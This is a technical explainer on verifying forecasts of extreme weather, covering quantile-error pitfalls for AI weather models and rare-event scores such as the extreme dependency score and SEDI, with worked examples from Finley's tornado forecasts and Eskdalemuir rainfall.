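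Rauba and colleagues used the quantile score to test GEM-2, with the 95th percentile for daily maximum temperature, rain, wind and 500 hPa geopotential, and the 5th for daily minimum temperature. GEM-2 beat a forecast based on past weather for the time of year at lead times up to 40 days, and also beat the American and European physics-based ensembles. The comparison with other AI models is less reliable for daily temperature extremes because several of those models do not produce daily maxima and minima. The researchers estimated these values from the typical daily temperature range, which may have weakened the tails of those models' forecasts.

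The quantile score needs a quantile for each case, which a single-valued forecast does not provide. In *Towards Fair Comparisons*, Biegert and colleagues convert single values into probability forecasts using isotonic distributional regression. This method bases each probability forecast on the outcomes that followed similar forecast values, and requires that a higher value never give a lower distribution. The conversion also removes systematic underprediction, so the resulting score measures the information in the forecast, and RQE is still needed to measure the underprediction.

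A high quantile is also not always an extreme value. On a calm day, the 95th percentile of a good forecast may be an ordinary breeze, and it counts as much in the average as the 95th percentile on a stormy day. Biegert and colleagues think it is generally more useful to weight a score towards outcomes above a high threshold than towards high quantiles of the forecast.

### Errors that cancel

Because RQE adds up signed errors, an overestimate at one level can hide an underestimate at another:

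| Percentile | True wind (m/s) | Forecast wind (m/s) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 12 | 13.2 | +10% |
| 99th | 18 | 18.9 | +5% |
| 99.9th | 24 | 22.8 | −5% |
| 99.99th | 30 | 27.0 | −10% |

The RQE is zero even though the forecast overestimates moderately strong winds and underestimates the most dangerous ones. Averaging the two ends of a distribution, as *Kunyu* does for anomalies, can also cancel out opposite errors. If cold extremes are 10% too strong and warm extremes 10% too weak, the average is again zero.

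The simplest remedy is to plot the relative error against the percentile, with a separate curve for each end of the distribution. *FourCastNet* shows plots of the top quantiles for one forecast, but its results over many dates are sums. Someone who needs a single number can average the absolute values, which gives 7.5% in this example. This average does not show whether the extremes are too strong or too weak, so the signed average should be reported with it. The formula in *ExEBench* has this drawback.

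### Units, zeros and signs

Scoring temperature as an anomaly stops the relative error from depending on the unit but makes it depend on the baseline. Suppose the true quantile is 40 °C and the forecast quantile is 37 °C. The error is −7.5% in Celsius and about −1% in kelvin. Measured from a normal of 30 °C for the time of year, the anomalies are 10 and 7, and the error is −30%. Measured from an annual average of 15 °C, they are 25 and 22, and the error is −12%. A seasonal baseline is usually more sensible for a heatwave, but a study should always state which baseline it uses and give the error in degrees as well.

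The same caution applies to geopotential. Xu and colleagues describe their model's overestimate of extremes in 500 hPa geopotential as slight, at around 0.001. If that is an average relative error in raw values, it amounts to about 58 m²/s², since the top quantiles of this variable are near 58,000 m²/s². Bi and colleagues report a typical error of 134.5 m²/s² for Pangu-Weather's three-day forecasts of the same variable, so a bias of 58 m²/s² would not be negligible.

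Quantiles near zero make the ratio unstable. If the true value is 0.5 °C and the forecast is 1.5 °C, an error of one degree is a relative error of +200%. In a dry region, the 90th percentile of six-hour rainfall may be exactly zero, which makes the relative error undefined.

The sign of the error reverses when the true quantile is negative. If the true quantile is −2 °C and the forecast quantile is −4 °C, the formula gives +100%, which suggests an overestimate although the forecast is too cold. Dividing by the variable's standard deviation, which is positive whenever the variable varies, avoids both problems.

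The top quantiles of eastward wind leave out strong easterlies, which can be the most destructive winds in a hurricane. A hurricane in the northern hemisphere rotates anticlockwise and usually has its strongest winds to the right of its path. If it is moving west, those winds are on its northern side and blow from the east. They are then at the bottom of the distribution of eastward wind, and a forecast could badly underestimate them without affecting the RQE. *Kunyu* avoids this problem by using wind speed.

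### Which places supply the tail

A global distribution mixes very different climates. Suppose the wind never exceeds 15 m/s at 90% of grid points and always exceeds it at the other 10%, which lie in a stormy part of the ocean. Every quantile from the 90th upwards then comes from that stormy region. A forecast could halve the wind everywhere else without changing the RQE.

A single global figure can hide large local differences between models. *Towards Fair Comparisons*, by Biegert and colleagues, identified the most informative model at each grid point, using the local 99th percentile as the threshold. FuXi came first in 28.2% of cases, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. These results concern how informative the forecasts are, not how strong their extremes are, but they show that the leading model varies considerably by location.

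Computing quantiles separately for each location is the obvious remedy, but it leaves few extremes at each one. That study had 702 forecasts per grid point at each lead time. About seven would exceed a local 99th percentile taken from the same data, and usually no more than one would exceed the 99.9th. A compromise for wind is to divide each value by the local 99th percentile of past observations before pooling, so that 1.2 means 20% above the local threshold everywhere. Using a separate threshold for each month would also keep the heat extremes from all falling in summer.

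Grid points near the poles also distort the tail, because they are closer together. A storm 100 km square covers about 13 points of a quarter-degree grid at the equator but about 75 at 80°N. *FourCastNet* and Bi and colleagues both weight their general accuracy scores by latitude, but not RQE. *Kunyu* leaves out everything beyond 60°, but this discards real storms, and a cell at 60° still has only half the area of one at the equator. Weighting each point by the cosine of its latitude keeps all the data and makes the 99th percentile the value exceeded over 1% of the Earth's surface.

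### When the reference is also too weak

RQE compares a forecast's extremes with those of a reference, which may be biased in the same way. If a cyclone's winds reach 60 m/s but ERA5 and the forecast both show 45 m/s, the relative error is zero, although the forecast is 25% too low. Bi and colleagues report that ERA5 substantially underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones because of its limited resolution. They add that Pangu-Weather, which was trained on ERA5, often predicts central pressures that are 50 hPa too high.

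Using another analysis helps only if it does not share the fault. *Beyond the record* (2026) shows how much the choice of analysis can matter in a related test, which measures errors in two-day forecasts of heat and cold records selected from ERA5. Every AI model tested has smaller errors than HRES when the reference is ERA5, but larger errors when the reference is the fields from which ECMWF starts its forecasts. For wind records, HRES has the smallest errors with either reference.

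Weather stations provide a more independent check. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* used 5,778 of them to test two AI ensembles and the IFS ensemble. For the AI ensembles, 50–52% of station records exceeded every member's forecast, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

Station data have their own drawbacks for RQE. A station measures one spot, while a grid value represents an average over hundreds of square kilometres, so even a perfect forecast of that average would tend to have a negative RQE against stations. Few stations are at sea, where many of the strongest winds occur.

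The same paper applies a statistical correction that treats disagreements between ERA5 and ECMWF's starting fields as random errors in deciding whether an extreme occurred. With this correction, the AI models beat the IFS on extremes whichever dataset is used as the truth. The method can account for errors that differ between the two datasets, but if both underestimate a cyclone's strength by the same amount, there is no disagreement from which to estimate the error.

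## Why common detection scores become uninformative as events get rarer

As the threshold rises, nearly every common detection score, including those Finley's critics proposed, approaches a fixed value that is the same for good and bad forecasts.

### Six years of rain at Eskdalemuir

The standard demonstration uses the rain gauge at Eskdalemuir. Stephenson and colleagues paired its 6,266 six-hour rainfall totals from 1998 to 2003 with forecasts from the Met Office's regional model for the nearest point on a 12 km grid. The gauge recorded no rain in 49% of the periods, and the model forecast none in 37%. For comparison, they also scored random forecasts and persistence forecasts, which repeat the rainfall of the previous six hours.

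The study defined events by rank, for example as totals in the wettest 10% of observations and the wettest 10% of forecasts. This makes the frequency bias 1 at every threshold, so the scores measure only how well forecast events coincide with observed events. Ferro and Stephenson found that, with the same threshold in millimetres for forecasts and observations, the model forecast events about 20% too often at low thresholds and about 10% too rarely above 4 mm.

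As the threshold rose, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell towards zero. The false-alarm rate has to fall. When there are as many forecast events as observed ones,

F = (1 − H)p / (1 − p)

If warnings are as frequent as events, the false alarm rate at a base rate of 1% is at most 1/99, even if every warning is false. The hit rate fell for all three kinds of forecast as events got rarer, although a perfect forecast would keep it at 1. It fell slowest for the Met Office model and fastest for the random forecasts.

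The odds ratio, ad/(bc), moved in the opposite direction. It is the odds of a warning when the event happens divided by the odds when it does not. Random forecasts have an odds ratio of 1, and Finley's had one of 45. As the threshold rose at Eskdalemuir, the odds ratio kept growing for the Met Office forecasts but levelled off for the persistence forecasts.

### Where the scores end up

Stephenson and colleagues worked out how each score behaves as the base rate approaches zero. In this table, n is the number of cases and a′ is the number of hits expected by chance, (a+b)(a+c)/n. "Skilful" describes a forecast whose hit rate falls to zero more slowly than that of a random forecast.

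| Score | Formula | Limit if skilful | Limit if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | (a+d)/n | 1 | 1 |
| Critical success index (CSI) | a/(a+b+c) | 0 | 0 |
| Equitable threat score (ETS) | (a−a′)/(a+b+c−a′) | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce score | H − F | 0 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | ad/(bc) | Infinity | 1 |

Only the odds ratio separates the two kinds of forecast in the limit, and it cannot separate one skilful forecast from another, because it grows without bound for both. The same limits apply to biased forecasts, provided that the frequency bias settles at some constant above zero. (A biased random forecast still has an odds ratio of 1.)

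The three scores that fall to zero also become nearly redundant for very rare events, because each mostly repeats the information in the hit rate, H. When events are forecast as often as they are observed, the CSI equals H / (2 − H), which is close to half the hit rate when H is small. The Peirce score approaches H because F becomes negligible. At Eskdalemuir, the Peirce score was about twice the ETS.

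The ETS is Gilbert's second score, which gave Finley 0.216. It still falls towards zero as events get rarer, even though it subtracts lucky hits, because lucky hits disappear even faster than real ones and soon make no difference. The ETS is also not fully equitable, despite its name. An equitable score has the same expected value for every random forecast, usually zero. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) show in *Equitability revisited* that the ETS does so only in an infinitely large sample. If two of four cases have the event and a guesser picks two at random, the expected ETS is 0.11. The excess drops below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 cases, so this flaw is minor compared with the fall towards zero.

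If a forecast is worse than random, its Peirce score is negative at moderate thresholds and rises towards zero as events become rarer. The forecast would therefore seem to improve on a plot of the score against the threshold.

### How fast the hits disappear

The hit rate can fall as the threshold rises, even if the forecast is equally good at every level. The stretched forecast from the normal case, for example, has the same spread as the outcome and a correlation of 0.8 with it. When the outcome is at its 99th percentile, 2.33 standard deviations above average, the forecast averages 1.86, with a standard deviation of 0.6. To score a hit, it must exceed its average by 0.47. When the outcome is at its 99.9th percentile, 3.09, the forecast averages 2.47 and must exceed that by 0.62. This gap grows with the threshold while the forecast's standard deviation stays at 0.6, so a hit becomes less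 likely.

Ledford and Tawn (1996), in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values*, introduced a more general description, which does not require normal distributions. Ferro, in *Verifying deterministic forecasts of extreme events*, applies it to forecasts. The derivation is easiest to follow if each value is replaced by a measure of its rarity:

1. Give a value exceeded one time in 10 the number 1, a value exceeded one time in 100 the number 2, and so on. Do this separately for forecasts and observations.
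2. At a base rate of 1%, an event is then any observation above 2, and a warning is any forecast above 2.
3. A hit requires both numbers to exceed 2, which is the same as requiring the smaller of the two to exceed 2. The problem now involves one number per case instead of a pair.
4. If the forecast always matches the observation, the smaller number exceeds 2 in 1% of cases. If they are unrelated, it does so in 1% of 1% of cases, or 0.01%.

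In general, a perfect forecast scores hits in a share p of all cases and a random one in a share p². The model assumes that the share for other forecasts is also a power of p when p is small:

a/n ≈ κ p^(1/η)

The exponent depends on η (eta), which lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 1/2 for a random one. The constant κ (kappa) scales the number of hits up or down at every base rate. Dividing by p gives the hit rate:

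H ≈ κ p^(1/η − 1)

This falls to zero as events get rarer whenever η is less than 1. With η = 0.8 and κ = 1, each tenfold drop in the base rate divides the number of hits by about 18, compared with 10 for a perfect forecast and 100 for a random one.

Ferro and Stephenson rescale η so that random forecasts get 0 and perfect forecasts get 1:

λ = 2η − 1

This number, lambda, measures extremal dependence, and its sign has a simple interpretation:

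- If λ is positive, hits disappear more slowly than they would by chance, so high forecasts and high observations tend to occur together.
- If λ is zero, hits disappear at the same rate as chance hits.
- If λ is negative, hits disappear faster than chance hits, so the highest forecasts tend to miss the highest observations.

A λ of 1 means that the hit rate approaches a constant above zero as the event becomes rarer, so even an imperfect forecast can have one. Stephenson and colleagues write that nobody has documented a λ of 1 for a weather forecasting system.

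Statisticians call forecasts and observations asymptotically independent if the hit rate falls to zero as events get rarer. The term can mislead, because such forecasts can still be far better than chance at every threshold used in practice. *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012), a review, explains that the limit of the hit rate is not enough to describe these pairs, because it is zero for all of them, including unrelated ones, while λ can take any value between −1 and 1.

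### One forecast at four base rates

Suppose λ is 0.6, roughly the value that Stephenson and colleagues presented for the Met Office's Eskdalemuir forecasts in their 2004 talk. Then η is 0.8, and if κ is 1 the hit rate is p^0.25. With as many forecast events as observed ones, the other scores follow from H and p:

| Base rate | Hit rate | CSI | ETS | Peirce score | Odds ratio | Hits compared with chance |
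|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 25 | 5.6 times |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 66 | 32 times |
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 263 | 178 times |
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1,234 | 1,000 times |

The extremal dependence is the same in every row, but the forecasts look nearly worthless for the rarest events if we judge them by the CSI, and about 50 times better for those events than for the common ones if we use the odds ratio.

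The low hit rate in the last row matters to users whichever score is used, because nine out of ten events occur without a warning and nine out of ten warnings are false. But the table shows that CSI values should not be compared across base rates. A CSI of 0.10 is poor for an event with a base rate of 10%, since random forecasts would get 0.05. For an event with a base rate of 0.1%, random forecasts would get only 0.0005. If κ is 1, a CSI of 0.10 corresponds to a λ of about 0.15 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

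This matters when comparing a model's skill at forecasting moderate and extreme weather. Stephenson and colleagues discuss a 2004 study of rainfall forecasts by Göber and colleagues, in which the odds ratio rose with the threshold while other scores fell. Göber and colleagues dismissed the falling scores as artefacts and attributed the rising odds ratio to heavy rain having clearer precursors. That explanation may be right, but the rising odds ratio is weak evidence for it, because any forecast with a λ between 0 and 1 will eventually show both trends as the threshold rises.

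Another example from Ferro uses daily rainfall forecasts from ERA-40, an older ECMWF reanalysis. The fitted values are η = 0.81 and κ = 1.16. By the formulas above, the Peirce score falls from 0.64 at a base rate of 10% to 0.39 at 1%, while the odds ratio rises from about 56 to 105. These trends are consistent because both come from the same fitted curve.

Raising the threshold lowers these scores because it leaves only the events for which a hit is harder to achieve, not simply because it leaves fewer events. The hit rate is a share of the observed events, so halving their number at random would leave it about the same. Ferro and Stephenson conclude that a score for rare events should measure how quickly performance declines.

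### The extreme dependency score

The extreme dependency score (EDS), which Stephenson and colleagues proposed for forecast verification in 2008, does this. They took the formula from earlier statistical work on pairs of extremes:

EDS = 2 log p / log(a/n) − 1

Here a/n is the share of all cases that are hits, which equals Hp. Any base of logarithm gives the same result. In the 1% row of the table, p is 0.01 and its base-10 logarithm is −2. a/n is 0.316 × 0.01 = 0.00316, and its logarithm is −2.5. The EDS is therefore 2 × (−2) / (−2.5) − 1 = 0.6.

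The other three rows also give 0.6. If the share of hits is exactly p^(1/η), its logarithm is log p divided by η, so log p cancels in the EDS, leaving 2η − 1, which is λ. Because it uses logarithms, the EDS measures how quickly hits disappear as events get rarer, and it need not shrink to zero itself. When events are forecast as often as they are observed, the EDS is 1 for a perfect forecast and, on average in a large sample, 0 for a random one.

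At Eskdalemuir, the EDS settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office forecasts and 0.35 for persistence before the threshold reached 5 mm. These values imply that for each tenfold drop in the base rate, the hit rate falls by a factor of about 1.6 for the Met Office model and 3 for persistence, compared with 10 for random forecasts. Ferro and Stephenson later repeated the calculation over a different range of base rates, without the random noise that the first study had added to offset rounding in the rainfall data, and found a limit near two-thirds for the Met Office forecasts.

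By contrast, the proportion correct was close to 1 for all three kinds of forecast above 10 mm, and the differences between them became increasingly hard to see. The Met Office model still had the highest Peirce score and ETS, and random forecasts had the lowest, but the gaps were small.

Heavy rain can have a high EDS because, as Stephenson and colleagues point out, it often belongs to a larger storm, which a model can in principle predict, while light rain often falls almost at random. The association between heavy rain in the forecasts and in the observations is hard to see in a plot of the raw data because most of the totals are small and crowd into one corner. When the study replaced each total with its rank, the plot showed a cluster of cases with both high forecasts and high observations.

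The EDS has faults of its own, including that its formula contains no false alarms, and these led Ferro and Stephenson to develop SEDI.

### A slow approach to the limit

For normally distributed pairs, λ equals the correlation, so a λ of 0.6 means that forecasts and observations are as closely linked in the far tail as normal variables with a correlation of 0.6. Normal pairs are therefore asymptotically independent at any correlation below 1.

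But scores approach λ very slowly in this case. With a correlation of 0.8, the hit rate is 0.56 at a base rate of 10%, 0.38 at 1% and 0.19 at 0.01%. The corresponding EDS values are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.69, so EDS is well below its limit of 0.8 even for an event that happens once in 10,000 cases. SEDI, which has the same limit, is about 0.70 at a base rate of 1%. Convergence is slow because κ drifts as the threshold rises for normal pairs, and logarithms make the effect of this drift fade only gradually.

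A simulation by Cooley (2006), in *Statistics for Near Independence in Multivariate Extremes*, shows how this can affect estimates. Cooley generated normal pairs with a correlation of 0.8, for which η is 0.9, and estimated η from the 100 most extreme points. The estimate was 0.684 (standard error 0.106), about two standard errors too low. It corresponds to a λ of 0.37 instead of 0.8. Chance may explain part of the gap, because this was only one simulated sample.

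Verification studies usually work far from the limit. Haiden (2014), in *Verification of extreme events in numerical weather prediction*, describes using scores such as SEDI for events that occur once or twice a year and examining the most extreme events case by case. For daily forecasts at a single location, that frequency is a base rate of about 0.3% to 0.5%. A score describes the forecasts at that threshold, and treating it as a measurement of λ or assuming that it applies to a once-in-a-century storm would be risky.

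### The constant in front

Even an exact value of λ would not determine the number of hits, which also depends on κ. Suppose two forecasts both have a λ of 0.6, but κ is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first has twice as many hits at every base rate, yet their EDS values approach the same limit as events get rarer. At a base rate of 1%, the EDS is 0.60 for the first and 0.43 for the second. At 0.01%, the second forecast's EDS has risen to 0.51, although it still has half as many hits as the first.

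The forecast with the higher λ can also be the worse one for the events a user cares about. Compare these two:

| Base rate | Hit rate with λ = 0.6, κ = 1 | Hit rate with λ = 0.8, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The forecast with the lower λ has more hits when the base rate is above about 0.7%, or between two and three events a year for daily forecasts, and fewer when it is below that. A flood agency that plans for much rarer events might prefer the forecast with the higher λ, while a road-gritting service that acts on dozens of frosts each winter would do better with the other. Ferro shows that one forecast has the higher hit rate at all small base rates only if its η and κ are both at least as high as the other's and at least one is higher.

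Ferro therefore estimates both parameters. *Verifying deterministic forecasts of extreme events* does this for daily rainfall in mid-Wales from January 2005 to November 2006, comparing the Met Office's Unified Model with another weather model, ALADIN. The CSI calculated directly from the contingency table degenerates at high thresholds, where few events remain, whereas the fitted probability model gives a smooth curve. *A Probability Model for Verifying Deterministic Forecasts of Extreme Events* describes the method and uses it to estimate scores at any degree of rarity. For events rarer than any in the data, those estimates depend on η and κ staying constant beyond the highest observed values, but the normal case shows that κ, at least, can keep changing.

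## How the symmetric extremal dependence index is built

The EDS formula uses the numbers of hits and observed events but not the number of false alarms. If Finley had forecast a tornado in all 2,803 cases, he would have caught all 51 of them and scored an EDS of 1, the same as a perfect forecaster. His actual EDS is 0.74. Someone who issued warnings at random in 55% of cases could expect to catch 28 tornadoes, as Finley did, and so would also score 0.74, but with about 1,510 false alarms instead of 72.

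Forcing the number of forecast events to equal the number of observed ones prevents this, but it isn't always possible. Finley issued plain yes-or-no forecasts, so there is no threshold to move. Between 2009 and 2011, researchers proposed three modified scores, the last of which is SEDI. They are easiest to compare if the EDS is first written in terms of the base rate p and the hit rate H:

EDS = (ln p − ln H) / (ln p + ln H)

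Here ln is the natural logarithm.

### Counting the warnings

Hogan, O'Connor and Illingworth (2009), in *Verification of cloud-fraction forecasts*, compared seven models' cloud forecasts with radar and lidar measurements from European sites. Cloud forecasts are hard to recalibrate because the cloud fraction is exactly zero about 80% of the time, and no threshold can divide a large group of identical values. They therefore wanted a score that would work on biased forecasts. Their symmetric extreme dependency score (SEDS) replaces the first p in the EDS with q, the share of all cases for which the forecaster predicts the event:

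SEDS = (ln q − ln H) / (ln p + ln H)

Always forecasting the event makes both q and H equal to 1, which gives a SEDS of 0. Finley's q is 100 / 2,803, or 0.036, and his SEDS is 0.59. If the forecaster predicts the event exactly as often as it happens, q equals p, and SEDS is the same as the EDS.

There is also a way to read SEDS directly. Random forecasts score hits in a share pq of all cases. Perfect forecasts have p = q and score hits in a share p, which is the square root of pq. SEDS measures where the actual share of hits lies on this scale of powers:

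a/n = (pq)^(1 / (1 + SEDS))

The power is 1 when SEDS is 0 and 1/2 when SEDS is 1.

Hogan and colleagues described SEDS as independent of how often the event occurs, but Ferro and Stephenson classify it as dependent on the base rate. The two descriptions refer to different properties. Hogan and colleagues meant that SEDS does not drift to a meaningless value as events become rarer. For Ferro and Stephenson, a score should depend only on the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, and SEDS also depends on the base rate p.

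### From EDI to SEDI

When a forecaster predicts a rare event as often as it occurs, F is close to p. Ferro and Stephenson therefore put F in place of p in the EDS, which gives the extremal dependence index (EDI):

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

False alarms now lower the score, and the base rate has gone. Finley's EDI is 0.72.

But EDI changes if we score the same forecasts as forecasts of "no tornado". Finley's correct negatives then become hits, so the hit rate is 1 − F, or 0.974, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − H, or 0.451. His EDI rises to 0.94. SEDI adds two terms that remove this difference:

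SEDI = [ln F + ln(1 − H) − ln H − ln(1 − F)] / [ln F + ln(1 − H) + ln H + ln(1 − F)]

For Finley's table, the four logarithms are:

| Term | Value | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| F | 72 / 2,752 = 0.0262 | −3.643 |
| H | 28 / 51 = 0.5490 | −0.600 |
| 1 − F | 0.9738 | −0.027 |
| 1 − H | 0.4510 | −0.796 |

The numerator is −3.643 − 0.796 + 0.600 + 0.027, or −3.81. The denominator is the sum of the same four logarithms, −5.07. SEDI is therefore −3.81 / −5.07 = 0.75, and swapping "tornado" and "no tornado" leaves it unchanged.

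"Symmetric" in SEDS means that the score stays the same if misses and false alarms are swapped, while in SEDI it means that the score stays the same if events and non-events are swapped. The documentation for yardstick, an R package in the tidymodels collection, includes an example in which SEDI is 0.823 whichever of two classes counts as the event.

Ferro and Stephenson do not argue that every score should have this property. Forecasts of tornadoes and forecasts of their absence have different hit rates and false-alarm rates, so a score of actual performance may reasonably differ between them. Ferro and Stephenson offer EDI and SEDI as alternatives with otherwise similar properties.

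### A scaled odds ratio

Apart from its sign, the numerator of SEDI is the logarithm of the odds ratio, which for Finley is ln 45.3, or 3.81. SEDI can therefore be written as

SEDI = ln(odds ratio) / −[ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]

A comparison of pairs makes the scaling easier to see. Pick one tornado case and one tornado-free case at random. The chance that Finley warned only for the tornado case is H(1 − F), or 53%. The chance that he warned only for the other one is F(1 − H), or 1.2%. Call these x (the right way round) and y (the wrong way round). The odds ratio is x/y, and SEDI is

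(ln y − ln x) / (ln y + ln x)

This is the EDI formula with x in place of H and y in place of F. Because x and y are both below 1, their logarithms are negative, so the difference between the logarithms cannot be larger in size than their sum. SEDI therefore always lies between −1 and 1. A higher hit rate raises x and lowers y, and a higher false-alarm rate does the reverse, so SEDI rises with H and falls with F.

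The EDS has no fixed range. With a base rate of 3/4, for instance, it cannot fall below −0.17. Ferro and Stephenson ask whether a forecast that scores −0.17 at that base rate is better or worse than one that scores −0.6 at a base rate of 1/4. The problem arises only when the event happens more than half the time, so it rarely matters for extremes.

### What happens as events get rarer

An older measure, Yule's Q (1900), maps the odds ratio into the same range with the formula (odds ratio − 1) / (odds ratio + 1). But the odds ratio of a skilful forecast grows without limit as events get rarer, so Q approaches 1 for good and mediocre forecasts alike. SEDI avoids this because its denominator also grows as events get rarer.

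The earlier example with λ = 0.6 and κ = 1 shows the difference:

| Base rate | ln(odds ratio) | Denominator | SEDI | EDI | Yule's Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.22 | 4.48 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.923 |
| 1% | 4.20 | 6.51 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.970 |
| 0.1% | 5.57 | 9.03 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.992 |
| 0.01% | 7.12 | 11.72 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.998 |

The EDS is 0.60 in every row, and SEDI approaches it from above. The reason takes three steps:

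1. As p becomes small, H and F both fall towards zero, so ln(1 − H) and ln(1 − F) also approach zero and SEDI approaches EDI.
2. F becomes nearly equal to p, so EDI approaches the EDS.
3. The EDS approaches λ.

Ferro and Stephenson found the same order at Eskdalemuir after recalibrating the rainfall forecasts. SEDI was highest and EDS lowest at most thresholds, and all three measures converged as the rain got heavier.

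SEDI values for moderate events, as in the first row, need careful interpretation. SEDI falls from 0.72 to 0.64 between base rates of 10% and 1%, although the extremal dependence is the same. A drop of that size between the 90th and 99th percentiles is therefore not evidence that a model handles extremes worse than ordinary bad weather.

### When only the base rate changes

Ferro and Stephenson demonstrate base-rate independence with three invented tables of 1,000 forecasts each. The first two describe the same forecasting system in a period with few events and a period with many. In the third, the system has changed so that it forecasts as many events as occur.

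| | Few events | Many events | Many events, system changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 55 | 165 | 195 |
| False alarms | 45 | 35 | 105 |
| Misses | 45 | 135 | 105 |
| Correct negatives | 855 | 665 | 595 |
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| H | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| EDS | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| SEDS | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| EDI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| SEDI | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

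In the first two columns, the forecaster catches the same share of events and raises false alarms in the same share of non-events, but the EDS falls from 0.59 to 0.34. An agency that tracked the EDS from year to year might conclude that its forecasts had got much worse. SEDS falls only slightly, while EDI and SEDI stay the same.

The argument for this property is that a forecaster cannot control how many storms occur. Ferro and Stephenson compare this to medical screening, where the share of people with a disease who test positive depends on the test, not on how many people are ill.

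However, this independence holds only if the extra events are of the same kind as before. A winter and a summer may differ in how many downpours they have and how predictable those downpours are, and SEDI will then change because H and F do. Raising the threshold also changes the kind of event, so SEDI can vary down the rows of the λ = 0.6 table even though it is independent of the base rate.

In the last column, SEDI drops from 0.71 to 0.66. If the only change to the system was a lower warning threshold, this drop occurs even though the forecasts contain as much information as before. So if an agency recalibrates its forecasts separately for each period, as Ferro and Stephenson advise, a change in the base rate can still affect SEDI through the choice of threshold.

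Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, tested several scores for yes-or-no forecasts on artificial tables and on wind forecasts from two similar model configurations. They had not expected EDI to work well outside its original purpose, but found that it assessed both rare and frequent events consistently, though it had some of the limitations common to such scores. This result is encouraging for SEDI, which they do not mention in their summary.

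### Random forecasts

A random forecaster warns equally often before events and non-events, so in a large sample H and F are equal, the odds ratio is 1 and SEDI is 0. SEDI is positive when forecasts do better than chance would on average and negative when they do worse, even if the forecasts are biased. The EDS has a meaningful zero only after recalibration. In an example from Hogan and colleagues, cloud occurs in 3 of 15 cases, and a model forecasts it 5 times and gets one hit, the number expected by chance. SEDS is 0 for these forecasts, but the EDS is 0.19.

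In small samples, the average score of random forecasts can be far from zero. Hogan and colleagues calculated this average for SEDS in *Equitability revisited*. With 1,000 cases and a base rate of 2%, random forecasts that predict the event as often as it occurs average about −0.5. The average comes within 0.01 of zero only with more than about 25,000 cases. Their rule of thumb is that chance alone should produce at least 10 hits. In Finley's table, chance would produce fewer than two, and random forecasts like his would average −0.15.

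They also suggest a correction, which subtracts the average score of random forecasts and rescales the result so that a perfect forecast still gets 1. This raises Finley's SEDS from 0.59 to 0.65. These calculations predate SEDI, but SEDI also uses logarithms of small counts, so it may have the same problem.

### Contours

A forecaster who lowers the warning threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms. The graph of H against F for every possible threshold is the relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from H = F = 0, where the forecaster never warns, to H = F = 1, where the forecaster always warns. One contingency table gives one point on this curve.

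Ideally, a score would have the same value all along a system's curve, since the forecaster's information is the same at every threshold. Ferro and Stephenson therefore check whether each score's contours, the lines on which its value is constant, could be ROC curves at all. For the EDS they could not. Its contours are horizontal because F does not affect it. SEDS contours generally miss the "never warn" corner. EDI and SEDI contours both run from corner to corner:

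- EDI = k when H = F^((1 − k)/(1 + k))
- SEDI = k when [F(1 − H)]^(1 − k) = [H(1 − F)]^(1 + k)

The contour through Finley's point, where F is 0.026 and H is 0.55, also passes through these combinations:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate needed for the same SEDI |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |

It is not known whether Finley could have reached the other points. A measure's contours can have a possible shape and still not fit a particular system. The odds ratio's contours also have a possible shape, but they fitted the Eskdalemuir forecasts of rain above 17.5 mm poorly. If a system's curve crosses the SEDI contours, its score depends on the threshold, and someone can raise the score by choosing a different threshold.

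The last row of the table shows that a high SEDI doesn't always mean few false alarms. Ferro and Stephenson write that SEDI approaches 1 only as the forecasts become nearly perfect. By their formula, however, it also approaches 1 if the false-alarm rate stays at 0.5 and the hit rate approaches 1. This happens very slowly. SEDI is 0.83 with one miss in 1,000 events and 0.91 with one in a million, so verification samples are usually too small for it to get very close to 1 this way.

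### Can a forecaster hedge?

One crude way to hedge is to change some forecasts at random. This adds no information, so it should not improve the score of a skilful forecaster. Here are Finley's expected scores after two such changes:

| Score | Original | Half the warnings withdrawn | Half the "no tornado" forecasts turned into warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDS | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| SEDS | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
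| EDI | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| SEDI | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The EDS rises to 0.88 when he adds about 1,350 random warnings. The other scores fall in both cases.

Ferro and Stephenson prove that withdrawing warnings at random moves EDI towards zero, which is an improvement only if EDI was negative to begin with. If the forecaster withdraws a share α of the warnings, H and F are both multiplied by 1 − α. The numerator of EDI does not change, because ln F and ln H shift by the same amount, but the denominator becomes ln F + ln H + 2 ln(1 − α), which is larger in magnitude.

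They have no such proof for SEDI. Their numerical experiments indicate that, as with EDI, withdrawing warnings at random improves SEDI only when SEDI is negative. If that is right, the same holds for adding warnings at random, because SEDI is symmetric and adding warnings is the same as withdrawing forecasts of "no event".

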